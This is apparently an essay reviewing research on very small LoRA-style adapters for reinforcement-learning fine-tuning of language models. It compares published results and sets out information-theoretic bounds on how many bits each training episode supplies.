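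However, the runs also differed in their text, since SFT used the dataset's answers and RL used the model's own. The rejection sampling results suggested that SFT on a model's own correct answers may change its weights much less, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on such answers could give a different result. Running SFT on them with 13 trained numbers would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of unfamiliar text.

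### How much of the gain survives?

Morris and colleagues also trained three Qwen models on harder mathematics and tested them on six benchmarks. As with Cai and colleagues' rank-one models, final accuracy includes what the untrained model could already do, so a more useful measure is the share of the gain from full training that the adapter keeps:

share = (adapter's score − untrained score) / (fully trained score − untrained score)

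Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 40.3 per cent before training and 55.2 per cent after full training. With only 13 trained parameters, it averaged 50.1 per cent, a gain of 9.8 points, or about 66 per cent of the 14.9-point gain from full training.

| Starting model | Trained numbers | Average score (%) | Share of full gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16 | 37.1 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 252 | 45.0 | 80 |
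| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 129,024 | 46.9 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 50.1 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | 53.2 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 392 | 54.4 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100,352 | 54.6 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 196 | 43.7 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 392 | 52.8 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 100,352 | 55.0 | 80 |

The number of parameters needed varies a lot between models. With 196 trained parameters, one 7-billion-parameter model kept 87 per cent of the gain from full training, while the other kept 29 per cent. The second model scored 62.0 per cent on MATH-500, slightly below its untrained score of 63.6. Even with 100,352 trained parameters, it missed a fifth of the gain. Full training also improved this model the most, by 22.3 points, so it may have had more to learn.

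These shares are approximate. The scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from another project, SimpleRL, whose training settings Morris and colleagues copied, and any difference in how the two groups ran the tests would distort the shares. One possible sign of a difference is that the table lists the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, while the separate GSM8K experiment starts from 76 per cent.

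The measured gain depends heavily on the baseline. Training thirteen parameters raised the GSM8K score by 15 points from a baseline of 76. From the higher baseline in the table, the gain was 3.6 points, about the same as with full training. If the lower baseline came from a prompt the untrained model handled badly, part of the 15-point gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected form.

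The averages also depend heavily on small tests. AIME 2024 and the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions set together have 70 problems but account for almost two-thirds of the average gain at 13 parameters. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the same adapter kept about 74 per cent of the gain.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to come close to the performance of full training. Morris and colleagues suggest that a handful of numbers may be enough to train models with trillions of weights for many tasks, but this is a long extrapolation from models with at most a few billion weights.

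### Results on Llama

Llama models gained much less than Qwen models from very small adapters. With fewer than five trained numbers, Llama barely improved on GSM8K, and it needed about 500 to reach 85 per cent. Among 3-billion-weight models with 100 trained numbers, Qwen averaged 74 per cent and Llama 60 per cent. Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen needs about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama to perform equally well.

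One possible reason is that Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining, a concern that Morris and colleagues raise. It might then need only a small update to use what it had learned. If so, 13 numbers are enough to bring out an existing skill, but a model without that skill would need more. This objection applies less to the rank-one result from Thinking Machines because that result also holds for Llama, but the adapter had 3 million parameters.

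The two groups of adapter researchers who tried to explain the small sizes gave similar reasons. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and mainly has to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. Wang and colleagues think that LoRA quickly learns the format the reward favours. In their runs, the best checkpoint usually came just before or around when the format reward became unstable, and further training often made the model worse. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish that the model learned only format.

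When the starting model can't solve any of the problems, a small adapter has no existing ability to strengthen. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 5,400 of the hardest DeepMath problems, and no type of adapter raised its score above 3.9 per cent. Adapter size may not be the cause, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, regardless of which parameters are trainable. Kazakov and Javat had enough computing power to run full fine-tuning only on Qwen, so Llama has no full fine-tuning score for comparison.

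### When small adapters fall behind

Other comparisons are less favourable to small adapters. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested more than a dozen ways of training a small part of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Their rank-one adapter ended with the same overall score as the model had before RLVR. They conclude that RLVR needs a minimum number of trainable parameters and that a rank-one adapter has too few.

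But the paper's overall scores are quite different from the plain averages of the six test scores listed beside them.

| Training | Overall score in the paper (%) | Plain average of the six tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9 | 37.8 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| DoRA | 46.6 | 40.6 |
| MiLoRA | 18.0 | 13.3 |
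| PiSSA | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Full fine-tuning raised the plain average by only about 2 points, and rank-32 LoRA didn't raise it at all. We can't learn much about how small an adapter can be from an experiment in which full training barely helps. The paper also reports that the rank-one adapter has 0.0015 per cent of the model's parameters, but its figure of 1.55 per cent for rank 32 implies about 0.05 per cent.

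Yin and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.00001, for every method in their main comparison. Morris and colleagues chose the best of seven rates for each size, up to 20 times higher. The difference in learning rates could explain much of the disagreement between the two papers, along with the model's smaller size and its earlier training to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers.

Tian, Li and Wang (2026) present a stronger challenge in *Growing and Transferring Pathways for LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They trained five models for 500 steps on MATH problems, with a learning rate of 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and ten times that for LoRA, the ratio that Thinking Machines recommends. LoRA still scored lower than full fine-tuning on MATH-500 for all five models.

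| Starting model | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) | DoRA (%) | Parallel adapter (%) | GrowRL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineMath-Llama-3B | 34.7 | 17.7 | 7.9 | 30.6 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.4 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.3 | 46.8 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67.0 | 58.0 | 55.7 | 68.6 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0 | 65.7 | 57.8 | 70.1 | 73.0 |

DoRA is a version of LoRA that stores the length and direction of each weight-matrix column separately. A parallel adapter is a small extra network beside the feed-forward network. GrowRL, Tian and colleagues' method, adds a small attention unit and a small feed-forward network to each layer. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it trains about 38.5 million parameters.

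LoRA may have scored lower because it learned more slowly, rather than because its adapters were too small. The scores in the table are averages over single answers. When Tian and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of eight answers was correct, LoRA came within 3 points of full fine-tuning or beat it on four of the five models. The adapted models could evidently solve most of the same problems, but less reliably. Longer runs at several learning rates would test whether LoRA was just slower. The results so far are good evidence that an ordinary LoRA recipe can lose a large part of the gain, but they don't establish a minimum adapter size.

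The table also contradicts Yin and colleagues' advice to replace LoRA with DoRA, since DoRA did worse than LoRA on all five models. In their own tests, DoRA's lead nearly vanished on a 7-billion-weight model, where it scored 55.0 per cent overall to LoRA's 54.8.

### Very short training runs

In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) limited each run to 24 hours on one GPU, or about $7 of compute. They trained five models of up to 1.5 billion weights, using adapters of rank 8, 64 and 256. Models consistently learned little with rank 8. Rank 256 worked far better for some of the models. The best, DeepScaleR, improved from 28.9% to 40.0% on AIME 2024 and from 58.8% to 79.2% on the 2023 competition problems.

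This may not conflict with the success of rank one elsewhere, because the runs had fewer than 300 steps, possibly too few for a small adapter. In one of Kazakov and Javat's experiments, a rank-8 adapter reached only 20.3 per cent after 168 steps, while its reward was still rising. With smaller batches, it trained for 674 steps on the same data and reached 78.1 per cent.

Step size may matter too. The LoRA formula that Khan and colleagues give doesn't divide the update by the rank. If their software didn't either, the first steps of a rank-256 adapter would have been about 32 times as large as those of a rank-8 adapter at the same learning rate. These larger steps would have made rank 256 learn faster, regardless of how much it could store. They would also help explain why accuracy on MATH-500 collapsed during training at the higher rank for two models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B.

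Two models improved on MATH-500 during training, but in the final tests on competition problems, their scores were within 0.1 points of their scores before training on all nine measures. Such a small difference would be surprising for one of them, Llama-3.2-1B, because its answers had almost doubled in length, so the tests may have run without the adapter. Full fine-tuning didn't fit on the graphics card, so the study also can't show how much of the gain from full fine-tuning any adapter kept.

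### When larger adapters fail

Performance can also drop when the trained part gets bigger. Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen3-8B at eight ranks on the hard DeepMath problems, using the same recipe each time.

| LoRA rank | Trained numbers (millions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 79.3 |
| 4 | 10.9 | 79.3 |
| 8 | 22 | 78.1 |
| 16 | 43.6 | 76.2 |
| 32 | 87.2 | 77.3 |
| 64 | 174 | 73.1 |
| 128 | 348 | 4.7 |
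| 256 | 696 | 2.3 |

Full fine-tuning scored 77.3 per cent with the same random seed, so the rank-one adapter did about as well by training 2.7 million parameters as full fine-tuning did by training 8 billion. The 2-point difference means little, because full fine-tuning averaged 73.2 per cent over three seeds with a standard deviation of 7.6. This result from another group supports the Thinking Machines finding.

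The collapse at rank 128 must come from the training rather than a shortage of capacity, since a rank-128 adapter can represent any rank-one update by leaving the other 127 directions at zero. Kazakov and Javat used the same learning rate at every rank. Larger batches made performance worse, lowering rank 64 to 8.7 per cent, and sampling more answers per problem didn't fix the failure at rank 256.

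According to Kazakov and Javat, Thinking Machines had trained the same base model at rank 128 without a collapse. Thinking Machines also used a constant learning rate. In Kazakov and Javat's setup, every method failed until they replaced the constant rate with one that rose at the start and then declined. Their setup was probably so close to unstable that a modest change in any setting could ruin a run.

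### Why did PiSSA fail?

PiSSA scored lowest in Yin and colleagues' comparison, at 0.2 per cent overall. Like LoRA, it trains two small matrices, but it starts them from the strongest directions of the pretrained matrix instead of from random numbers and zeros. It then subtracts their product from the frozen part, so the model's answers are unchanged at the start of training. MiLoRA, a related method that starts from the weakest directions, scored 18.0 per cent.

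Yin and colleagues explain the PiSSA result with the theory from *The Path Not Taken* that RL updates avoid a model's principal directions. PiSSA trains exactly those directions, so on this account it works against RL. By the same reasoning, MiLoRA should have done well, but its updates ended up in the principal directions too. Yin and colleagues argue that MiLoRA's starting matrices were too close to zero to have any influence, so the gradient determined the direction of the updates.

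TinyLoRA is a problem for the explanation that RL avoids the strong directions, because it confines the whole update to the two strongest directions of each matrix and RL still improved the model. The explanation for MiLoRA has a similar gap, because ordinary LoRA trains without trouble even though its product BA starts at exactly zero. Yin and colleagues themselves found that the updates from full fine-tuning were spread evenly over strong and weak directions, which one wouldn't expect if RL avoided the strong ones.

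A simpler explanation may be that the learning rate is too high for PiSSA. In ordinary LoRA, only changes to B have any effect at first, and the small random numbers in A keep that effect small. PiSSA starts with two larger matrices, each of which multiplies any change to the other, so a step at the same learning rate probably moves the adapted weights much further. Lowering PiSSA's learning rate would be an easy test, and Thinking Machines lists PiSSA among the methods it would like to see tested with a proper search over learning rates.

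### Puzzles instead of mathematics

Kazakov and Javat also trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 logic puzzles from a collection called Enigmata and tested it on the collection's separate evaluation set.

| Training | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 11.8 |
| DoRA, rank 16 | 16.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 19.1 |
| QuanTA | 20.6 |

QuanTA builds its update from a chain of small tables of numbers. The update can have a high rank even though it trains only about 35 million parameters, less than half a per cent of the model.

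Rank-8 LoRA had matched full fine-tuning on the hard mathematics problems, but its solve rate on these puzzles was 7 percentage points lower. Small adapters that work well in mathematics may therefore not work as well for other kinds of reasoning, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data contained fewer such puzzles. QuanTA did slightly better than full fine-tuning while training a tiny fraction of the weights, which suggests that the number of trained parameters isn't the main obstacle. Kazakov and Javat ran each method only once and tried LoRA at a single rank, so a higher rank or a better learning rate might have closed the gap.

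## How many bits of information does one episode carry?

Thinking Machines expected RL to need little adapter capacity because one episode carries a limited amount of information. John Schulman, who wrote the article with colleagues there, derived an upper bound on that amount from the form of the policy gradient. Comparing the bound with how much a trained parameter can store gives a rough idea of how large an adapter needs to be. The argument uses two quantities from information theory, entropy and mutual information.

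### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. If each possible outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For a reward that is either pass or fail, with success rate p, this becomes

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 50 per cent, the outcome of an episode carries 1 bit, the same as a fair coin flip. At 10 per cent, a pass carries log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and a fail only 0.15 bits. The entropy is the average of the two, weighted by how often each happens, which is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits.

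| Success rate (%) | Bits from a pass | Bits from a fail | Entropy (average bits per episode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 6.64 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The entropies are the same at pass rates of 90 and 99 per cent, with pass and fail swapped. The 1-bit limit applies to the average over episodes, and a single surprising episode can supply more.

The success rate on each problem matters more than the overall rate. If a model always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest, its overall success rate is 50 per cent, but anyone who knows which problems it solves can predict every reward. The model would learn nothing from GRPO training on these answers.

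Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is the uncertainty about X minus the uncertainty that remains, on average, after seeing Y:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Suppose a checker accepts one of four answers, each equally likely to be the right one, so a learner starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. The learner submits one answer. A quarter of the time it passes and no uncertainty remains. Otherwise three candidates are left, which is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The average uncertainty afterwards is 1.19 bits, so the reward supplies 0.81 bits on average, which is also the entropy of a reward with a 25 per cent success rate. If the checker misgraded one answer in ten, the same attempt would supply only 0.41 bits.

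A personal blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, tests this kind of reasoning on a toy task, memorising a random number between 1 and N. In supervised learning, the training signal is the number itself, which carries log₂ N bits, while in RL it is only whether a guess was right. Theory predicts that the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to N for RL and stays constant for supervised learning, and the blogger reports that 60 training runs matched this prediction.

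The post also describes the RL signal as "too high/too low", which is much more informative than "right" or "wrong", although both signals have two possible values. When guessing a number up to 1,000, a learner told "too high" or "too low" can halve the range each time and finish within ten guesses, with each reply supplying close to one bit. A learner told only "right" or "wrong" needs about 500 guesses on average, and the first reply supplies about 0.01 bits.

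### The bound, line by line

Schulman treats an episode as a message about the reward function R, the rule that determines which answers pass. He then asks how much information about R the resulting gradient can contain.

1. For one episode, the policy gradient is G = S · Adv. Here S is the familiar term ∇ log π(τ) for the episode's text τ, called the score vector, and Adv is the advantage, a single number.

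2. Multiplying S by Adv can't create information about R, so

   I(G; R | history) ≤ I((S, Adv); R | history)

This is the data processing inequality. No calculation on data can add information about where the data came from. "History" means the current weights and everything that happened earlier in training.

3. The model writes its answer before the checker scores it. Given the history, S therefore depends only on the model and on random sampling, and it reveals nothing new about R. All the remaining information must come from the advantage:

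   I((S, Adv); R | history) = I(Adv; R | S, history)

4. The advantage can't reveal more than its own entropy, so this is at most H(Adv). If the advantage has B possible values, H(Adv) is at most log₂ B.

In full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight model, S has 8 billion entries, but the limit is the same as for a model with a single weight. Each episode's limit already takes the earlier episodes into account, so the limits add up over a run, and N pass/fail episodes can supply at most N bits about R. Adam, clipping and the KL penalty change the gradients without using any more information from the checker, so they can't raise the total.

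GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward, so the advantage can take more than two values. In a group of four answers it can take seven, from −0.75 to +0.75, so one advantage carries at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. But the four advantages aren't independent, because they are all computed from the same four pass/fail rewards, so together they carry at most 4 bits. Morris and colleagues count the same way and put the useful information in a group of k answers at k · H(R) bits, where R is now the reward itself.

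The bound limits only how much information about the reward function an update can contain, so an update can still have nearly full rank and change billions of weights. Most of the detail in an update comes from the pretrained model and the random choices made when sampling answers. Someone who had the starting weights, training code, problems and random seeds would need only the list of passes and fails to reproduce the final weights, provided the computer's arithmetic repeated exactly.

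An episode can also carry less information than the bound allows. Thinking Machines points out that a model that never earns a reward has an advantage with zero entropy and learns nothing. In *Policy Information Capacity*, Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021) proposed a related measure of task difficulty, the mutual information between a policy's parameters and its total reward in an episode. This is high when different parameter settings reliably earn different rewards, and close to zero when almost every setting fails.

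### Comparing the bits with the size of the adapter

The MATH runs at Thinking Machines had 320,000 episodes, from 32 answers to each of 10,000 problems. At one bit each, these episodes can supply at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The rank-one adapter has 3 million parameters, nearly ten for every bit.

Training doesn't fill all 16 bits of a bf16 parameter with useful information. Thinking Machines cites Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who trained neural networks on synthetic datasets with a known amount of information and found that the networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. This figure is the most a network absorbs after very long training, so it doesn't measure how fast a network learns.

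At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-one adapter could hold about 6 million bits, roughly 19 times what the rewards could supply. The part of a rank-one adapter for a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would hold about 16,000 bits, far fewer than it takes up in memory. These estimates rest on a big assumption, that the rate for whole networks trained on synthetic facts also applies to adapters trained with RL. However, the adapter in the MATH experiment would still have enough capacity if the true rate were considerably lower.

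DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 512 episodes per step, or about 5.3 million in total. At up to one bit each, these could supply 5.3 million bits, which would take about 2.7 million parameters to store at two bits per parameter. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce DeepSeek's results, but this is unconfirmed, and the longest experiments with rank-one adapters have been much smaller than DeepSeek's training run.

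For supervised fine-tuning, the total loss in the first pass through a dataset is an upper limit on the bits needed to memorise it. The loss is usually about 1 bit per token, so 10,000 example solutions of 500 tokens each would contain about 5 million bits, close to the rank-one adapter's estimated capacity. A model that only needs to do well on new text can store less information, but nobody has a good way to estimate how much less.

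Training can also fail to find a good solution even when an adapter has enough capacity. Attention-only adapters did worse than feed-forward adapters of about the same size.

### Ninety thousand episodes and 208 bits

Morris and colleagues, by contrast, trained only 13 numbers, which can store at most 13 × 16 = 208 bits in bf16. Their GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, four answers per problem and three passes through the data, which makes 90,000 episodes. At no more than one bit per episode, the rewards could supply at most 90,000 bits, more than 400 times the adapter's storage limit.

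The figure of 90,000 bits is high because the model already solved most of the problems. If its success rate in training was similar to its test scores, which rose from 76 to 91 per cent, each episode supplied at most about 0.8 bits at the start and 0.44 at the end. The total would then be between 40,000 and 72,000 bits, still hundreds of times more than the adapter can hold.

The adapter's storage capacity limits how much information about the rewards it can retain, so almost all the information in those rewards was either lost or never needed. Much of it concerned individual problems. For example, a pass for answering 408 to 17 × 24 reveals the answer to that problem, but remembering it wouldn't help with a different one. The information that helps with new problems may amount to a few general habits of style and format. Counting episodes can therefore greatly overstate how much a model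 needs to learn.

The 208 bits select one of at most 2²⁰⁸ versions of a model that could already solve most of the school mathematics problems, so they don't contain everything needed to solve them. The storage needed also depends on the model. Llama needed about 500 numbers, or about 8,000 bits, on the same problems.

How the bits are divided among parameters also matters. Morris and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with updates of less than 1 kilobyte, storing the trained numbers in different formats. For the same number of bytes, 32-bit numbers worked better than 16-bit ones, even though there were half as many of them. If each parameter stored 2 bits whatever its format, the 16-bit updates should have worked better because they had more parameters. At that rate, 13 parameters would hold only 26 bits, so the rate probably doesn't apply to adapters this small.

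### Bits per token

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord applies similar counting to the cost of training. A model gets information from each token in pretraining, but in RL it may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single pass or fail.

Ord starts with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, which allows at most about 16 bits per token. Some tokens are much more common than others, which brings this down to about 11 bits. A well-trained model can also use the preceding text to predict the next token, so he estimates that each token supplies only about 3 new bits for most of pretraining.

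For RL, he takes 10,000 tokens as the typical length of a long reasoning episode, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. He guesses that OpenAI's o3 model wrote about a million tokens on a harder task that took people about an hour and a half. A pass or fail on such a task gives less than a millionth of a bit per token.

Ord checks his 3-bit estimate against GPT-4, which he takes to have about a trillion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text. He counts roughly 30 bits of storage per parameter, which comes to 3 bits per training token. At Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter, the model could store only 0.2 bits per token, so this check gives his estimate little support. His main comparison still holds, because 0.2 bits per token is about 200,000 times the per-token limit for the longest RL episodes.

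These ratios compare upper limits, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, and a model may absorb much less than the limit in either kind of training. Some bits are also more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty forum comment can take many bits to specify and be nearly useless, whereas whether the model succeeded is almost always relevant to the task. Ord suspects that RL can still teach narrow skills in great depth, but that models will improve less on subjects outside their RL training.

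### Why a few bits can be enough

RL can noticeably improve a model in as few as ten steps, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post replying to Ord's argument. Ten steps the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would supply at most 5,120 bits, or 640 bytes. The post argues that this can be enough because the bits concern exactly what the developer wants to improve. Next-token prediction supplies far more bits, but most of them are irrelevant to solving the task.

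Morris and colleagues similarly argue that SFT needs more capacity because only RL has rewards to pick out the features that matter. Sampling many answers separates these features from irrelevant ones, because useful features appear more often in answers with positive advantages, while irrelevant features appear about equally often in answers with positive and negative advantages.

The four answers to 17 × 24 in the opening example have advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Suppose the first two begin with the word "Let", and the first and last include a check of the multiplication. The pushes on "Let" are +1 and −1, so they roughly cancel, while the two +1 pushes on checking add up. In a group this small, an irrelevant word could easily appear in both correct answers by chance, but such coincidences tend to average out with more samples.

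Morris and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. The imitation experiment by Akgül and colleagues is somewhat at odds with it, because fairly small adapters learned from detailed targets at every token. Such targets may not require much capacity if most of them match what the model would have written.

The *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* post also presents it as a puzzle that repeated SFT on a model's own successful answers works less well than RL, even though SFT has a loss at every token. Most of the puzzle disappears when we count only information about the reward. The model wrote those tokens itself, so their text reveals nothing new about the reward function. The only new information is which answers passed, and RL gets that too. A policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline is the same as SFT on the successful answers, as long as the model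 has just written them. RL's advantage may come from making wrong answers less likely, since this kind of SFT discards them.

The post mentions that an attempt may fail because of one incorrect tool call or a missing box around the final answer. The reward bit then reflects tool use or formatting, however good the reasoning was, so the post's description of the reward as "all signal" is also too generous.

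The small supply of bits explains why RL depends so much on the starting model. According to the post, RL can only make changes that are relatively few bits away from what the model already does, so it couldn't teach a model English from scratch. Developers therefore often add "mid-training", an extra stage of next-token prediction on texts that resemble the behaviour they want. This raises the success rate before RL begins, so that the rewards vary enough to carry some information, and reduces the number of bits RL has to supply.

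### Learning about the environment

The bound limits what an episode reveals about the reward function. An AI agent also receives text from outside, such as search results, error messages or file contents. This text becomes part of the episode, and the score vector S depends on it. Step 3 of the derivation still holds for the reward function, but S can also contain information about the environment, and the entropy of the advantage doesn't limit the amount of that information.

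Suppose an agent has to open a locked file, finds an eight-digit code in an error message, types it and passes. The update makes the agent more likely to type those digits in similar situations. A random eight-digit code contains about 27 bits, and all of them can affect the update, even though the reward was only a single pass. The weights may retain less of the code than this, because the gradient for those tokens would be small if the agent was already nearly certain to copy the code after reading it. The effects of details unrelated to success should also tend to cancel over many episodes, as those of irrelevant words do.

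An agent that performs well may need to learn a lot about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, analysed an environment with n states and m possible actions in each. They assumed that every way the environment could respond to those actions was equally likely beforehand. They proved that a deterministic policy that is optimal for any non-constant reward then reveals exactly

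n log₂ m bits

about the environment. With 1,000 states and four actions, this is 2,000 bits. Such a policy is a list of 1,000 choices, and each choice among four equally likely actions is worth 2 bits. The reward could be as simple as reaching one particular state.

This theorem concerns a policy that is already optimal, so it doesn't give the number of episodes needed to learn one. Real environments are also far from uniformly random, and a pretrained model starts with a good deal of information about them. Still, someone who counts only the rewards could badly underestimate what an agent has learned.

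### Rewards with more bits

The 1-bit limit applies when each episode receives a single pass or fail, and a graded reward can carry more. A 32-bit number can in theory carry up to 32 bits, but according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, a model is unlikely to get more than a few useful bits from it. If an essay is scored to seven decimal places, for example, the last few decimals contain no useful information.

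Another option is to give each step of an answer its own advantage. Lu (2025), in *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?*, summarises an article on this by Yingru Li, *Information Bandwidth in Reinforcement Learning*. With a separate advantage A_t at each step, the gradient becomes

G = Σₜ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) · A_t

where a_t is the action at step t and s_t is the situation in which the model takes it. The limit rises from the entropy of one number to the entropy of the whole sequence of rewards, H(r). This helps only if the steps bring new information. Spreading a single final pass or fail over 50 steps still leaves at most 1 bit.

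Lu gives the limit for a single advantage as log₂ B and calls B the batch size. In the Thinking Machines derivation, B is the number of values the advantage can take. The difference matters because a larger batch contains more episodes, but each episode still gets only a pass or fail.

*Learning to Think* (2025) aims to make models reason with fewer wasted steps by rewarding intermediate progress, without extra human labels. It divides the answer to a question into several stages and rewards each stage based on an estimate of how much information the model's parameters gain about producing a correct answer. A penalty discourages excessive updating.

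Distillation on the model's own answers supplies a signal at every token. A stronger teacher model reads what the student has written, and the reward for each token is

r_t = log π_teacher − log π_student

which is positive when the teacher considers the token more likely than the student does. In model-based RL, the model learns to predict what its environment will do next, so each observation can teach it something even if the episode fails. Thinking Machines gives this as an example of a method to which the 1-bit limit may not apply.

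### Does a denser reward need a bigger adapter?

If information determines how large an adapter needs to be, denser rewards should eventually require higher ranks. Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a student project for a Stanford course in 2026, tested this with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH problems. All the runs used GRPO, with one of three kinds of reward:

- an outcome reward, with one pass or fail per answer
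- a process reward, in which a separate model scored each reasoning step without seeing the correct answer
- a distillation reward at every token, from the larger Qwen3-8B.

Gernitis ran each kind with five adapter ranks and with full fine-tuning, using three random seeds per setup, for a total of 54 runs. The table shows average percentage accuracy on 100 test problems. The untrained model scored 37.5%. The process column gives the highest accuracy during training because all of those runs later collapsed.

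| LoRA rank | Outcome reward | Process reward (peak) | Distillation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 46.7 | 42.7 |
| 4 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 40.7 |
| 16 | 52.7 | 45.7 | 45.0 |
| 64 | 53.7 | 48.3 | 44.0 |
| 256 | 54.7 | 51.0 | 43.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.3 | 48.3 | 42.0 |

The rank-one adapter came within 2 percentage points of full fine-tuning with every reward, and there is no clear trend with rank. Three of the 15 adapter results lie more than one standard deviation from full fine-tuning, including the 46.7 per cent for rank 4 with the outcome reward, although Gernitis states that all of them lie within one. With only 100 test problems, the project's estimate of the noise in each score is about 5 points.

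Gernitis concludes that the experiment falsifies the idea that information determines the required capacity. That goes too far, because the runs were probably too short to fill even the smallest adapter. Each had 100 steps with 16 answers per step, so the outcome reward supplied at most 1,600 bits. The distillation runs covered at most about 2.5 million tokens, and the student and teacher would already have agreed on many of them. If no adapter was full, extra rank would make no difference, whether or not information determines the required capacity.

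The project is more informative about the quality of the extra bits. The outcome reward was the sparsest but produced the most accurate models, while distillation raised accuracy by only about 5 points. Gernitis suggests that distillation rewards resemblance to the teacher, which isn't quite the same as being correct. According to the project, an earlier Thinking Machines article reported that this kind of distillation was 50 to 100 times faster than RL with outcome rewards, so the poor result may depend on the short runs or the choice of teacher.

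The process reward failed. The software calculated each step's advantage by adding up the scores of all the remaining steps, so answers with many steps produced very large advantages. The spread of these advantages peaked at about nine times the normal level, which had much the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by nine. The models wrote more and more steps until they reached the length limit without giving an answer, and accuracy fell to zero at every rank. The process reward supplied more bits than a pass-or-fail reward, but the models learned from it that longer answers scored better.

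A stronger test of the capacity argument would continue training with a dense reward until the estimated number of bits supplied far exceeded what a rank-one adapter can hold. If the rank-one adapter then fell behind but higher-rank adapters didn't, as happens in supervised fine-tuning on large datasets, the likely cause would be lack of capacity.

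## Does a small change to the weights mean a small change in behaviour?

A very small adapter can make a model much better at mathematics. It might also make a model harmful, since a single bit is enough to choose between two very different behaviours. Whether a small update keeps a model close to its old behaviour depends on the sense in which the update is small. There are four common measures:

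- the number of weights that changed
- the rank of the update
- the length of the update, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes
- the KL divergence between the outputs of the old and new models.

Only KL divergence compares what the models write. The other three describe the weights.

### One weight can be enough

Suppose a model has to answer "yes" or "no" and gives each a probability of 50 per cent. It computes a score for each word, and adding c to the score for "yes" changes that word's probability to 1/(1 + e^(−c)). Now take one weight that feeds into this score, with an input of 1, and add c to it. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is

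D_KL(π_old ‖ π_new) = ln cosh(c/2)

where cosh z is the average of e^z and e^(−z).

| c | Weights changed | Rank | Length | Probability of "yes" (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73.1 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 99.995 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | nearly 100 | 49.3 |

The same is true of any rank-one update. It has the form ΔW = c·b·aᵀ, where b is a column and aᵀ is a row, each of length 1. For an input x, it changes the matrix's output by

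ΔW x = c(a · x)b

The rank is one for every non-zero c, but the change in the output grows without limit as c increases, unless a · x is zero. A cap on rank therefore doesn't limit how much the output can change. A cap on the number of stored bits doesn't either, because one bf16 number can be as large as about 3 × 10³⁸.

A cap on length limits the update, but updates of the same length can have very different effects. Altaf's random update was as long as the one from real post-training, but it ruined the model's arithmetic. The rotation in *The Path Not Taken* altered the value and output matrices without changing the model's answers.

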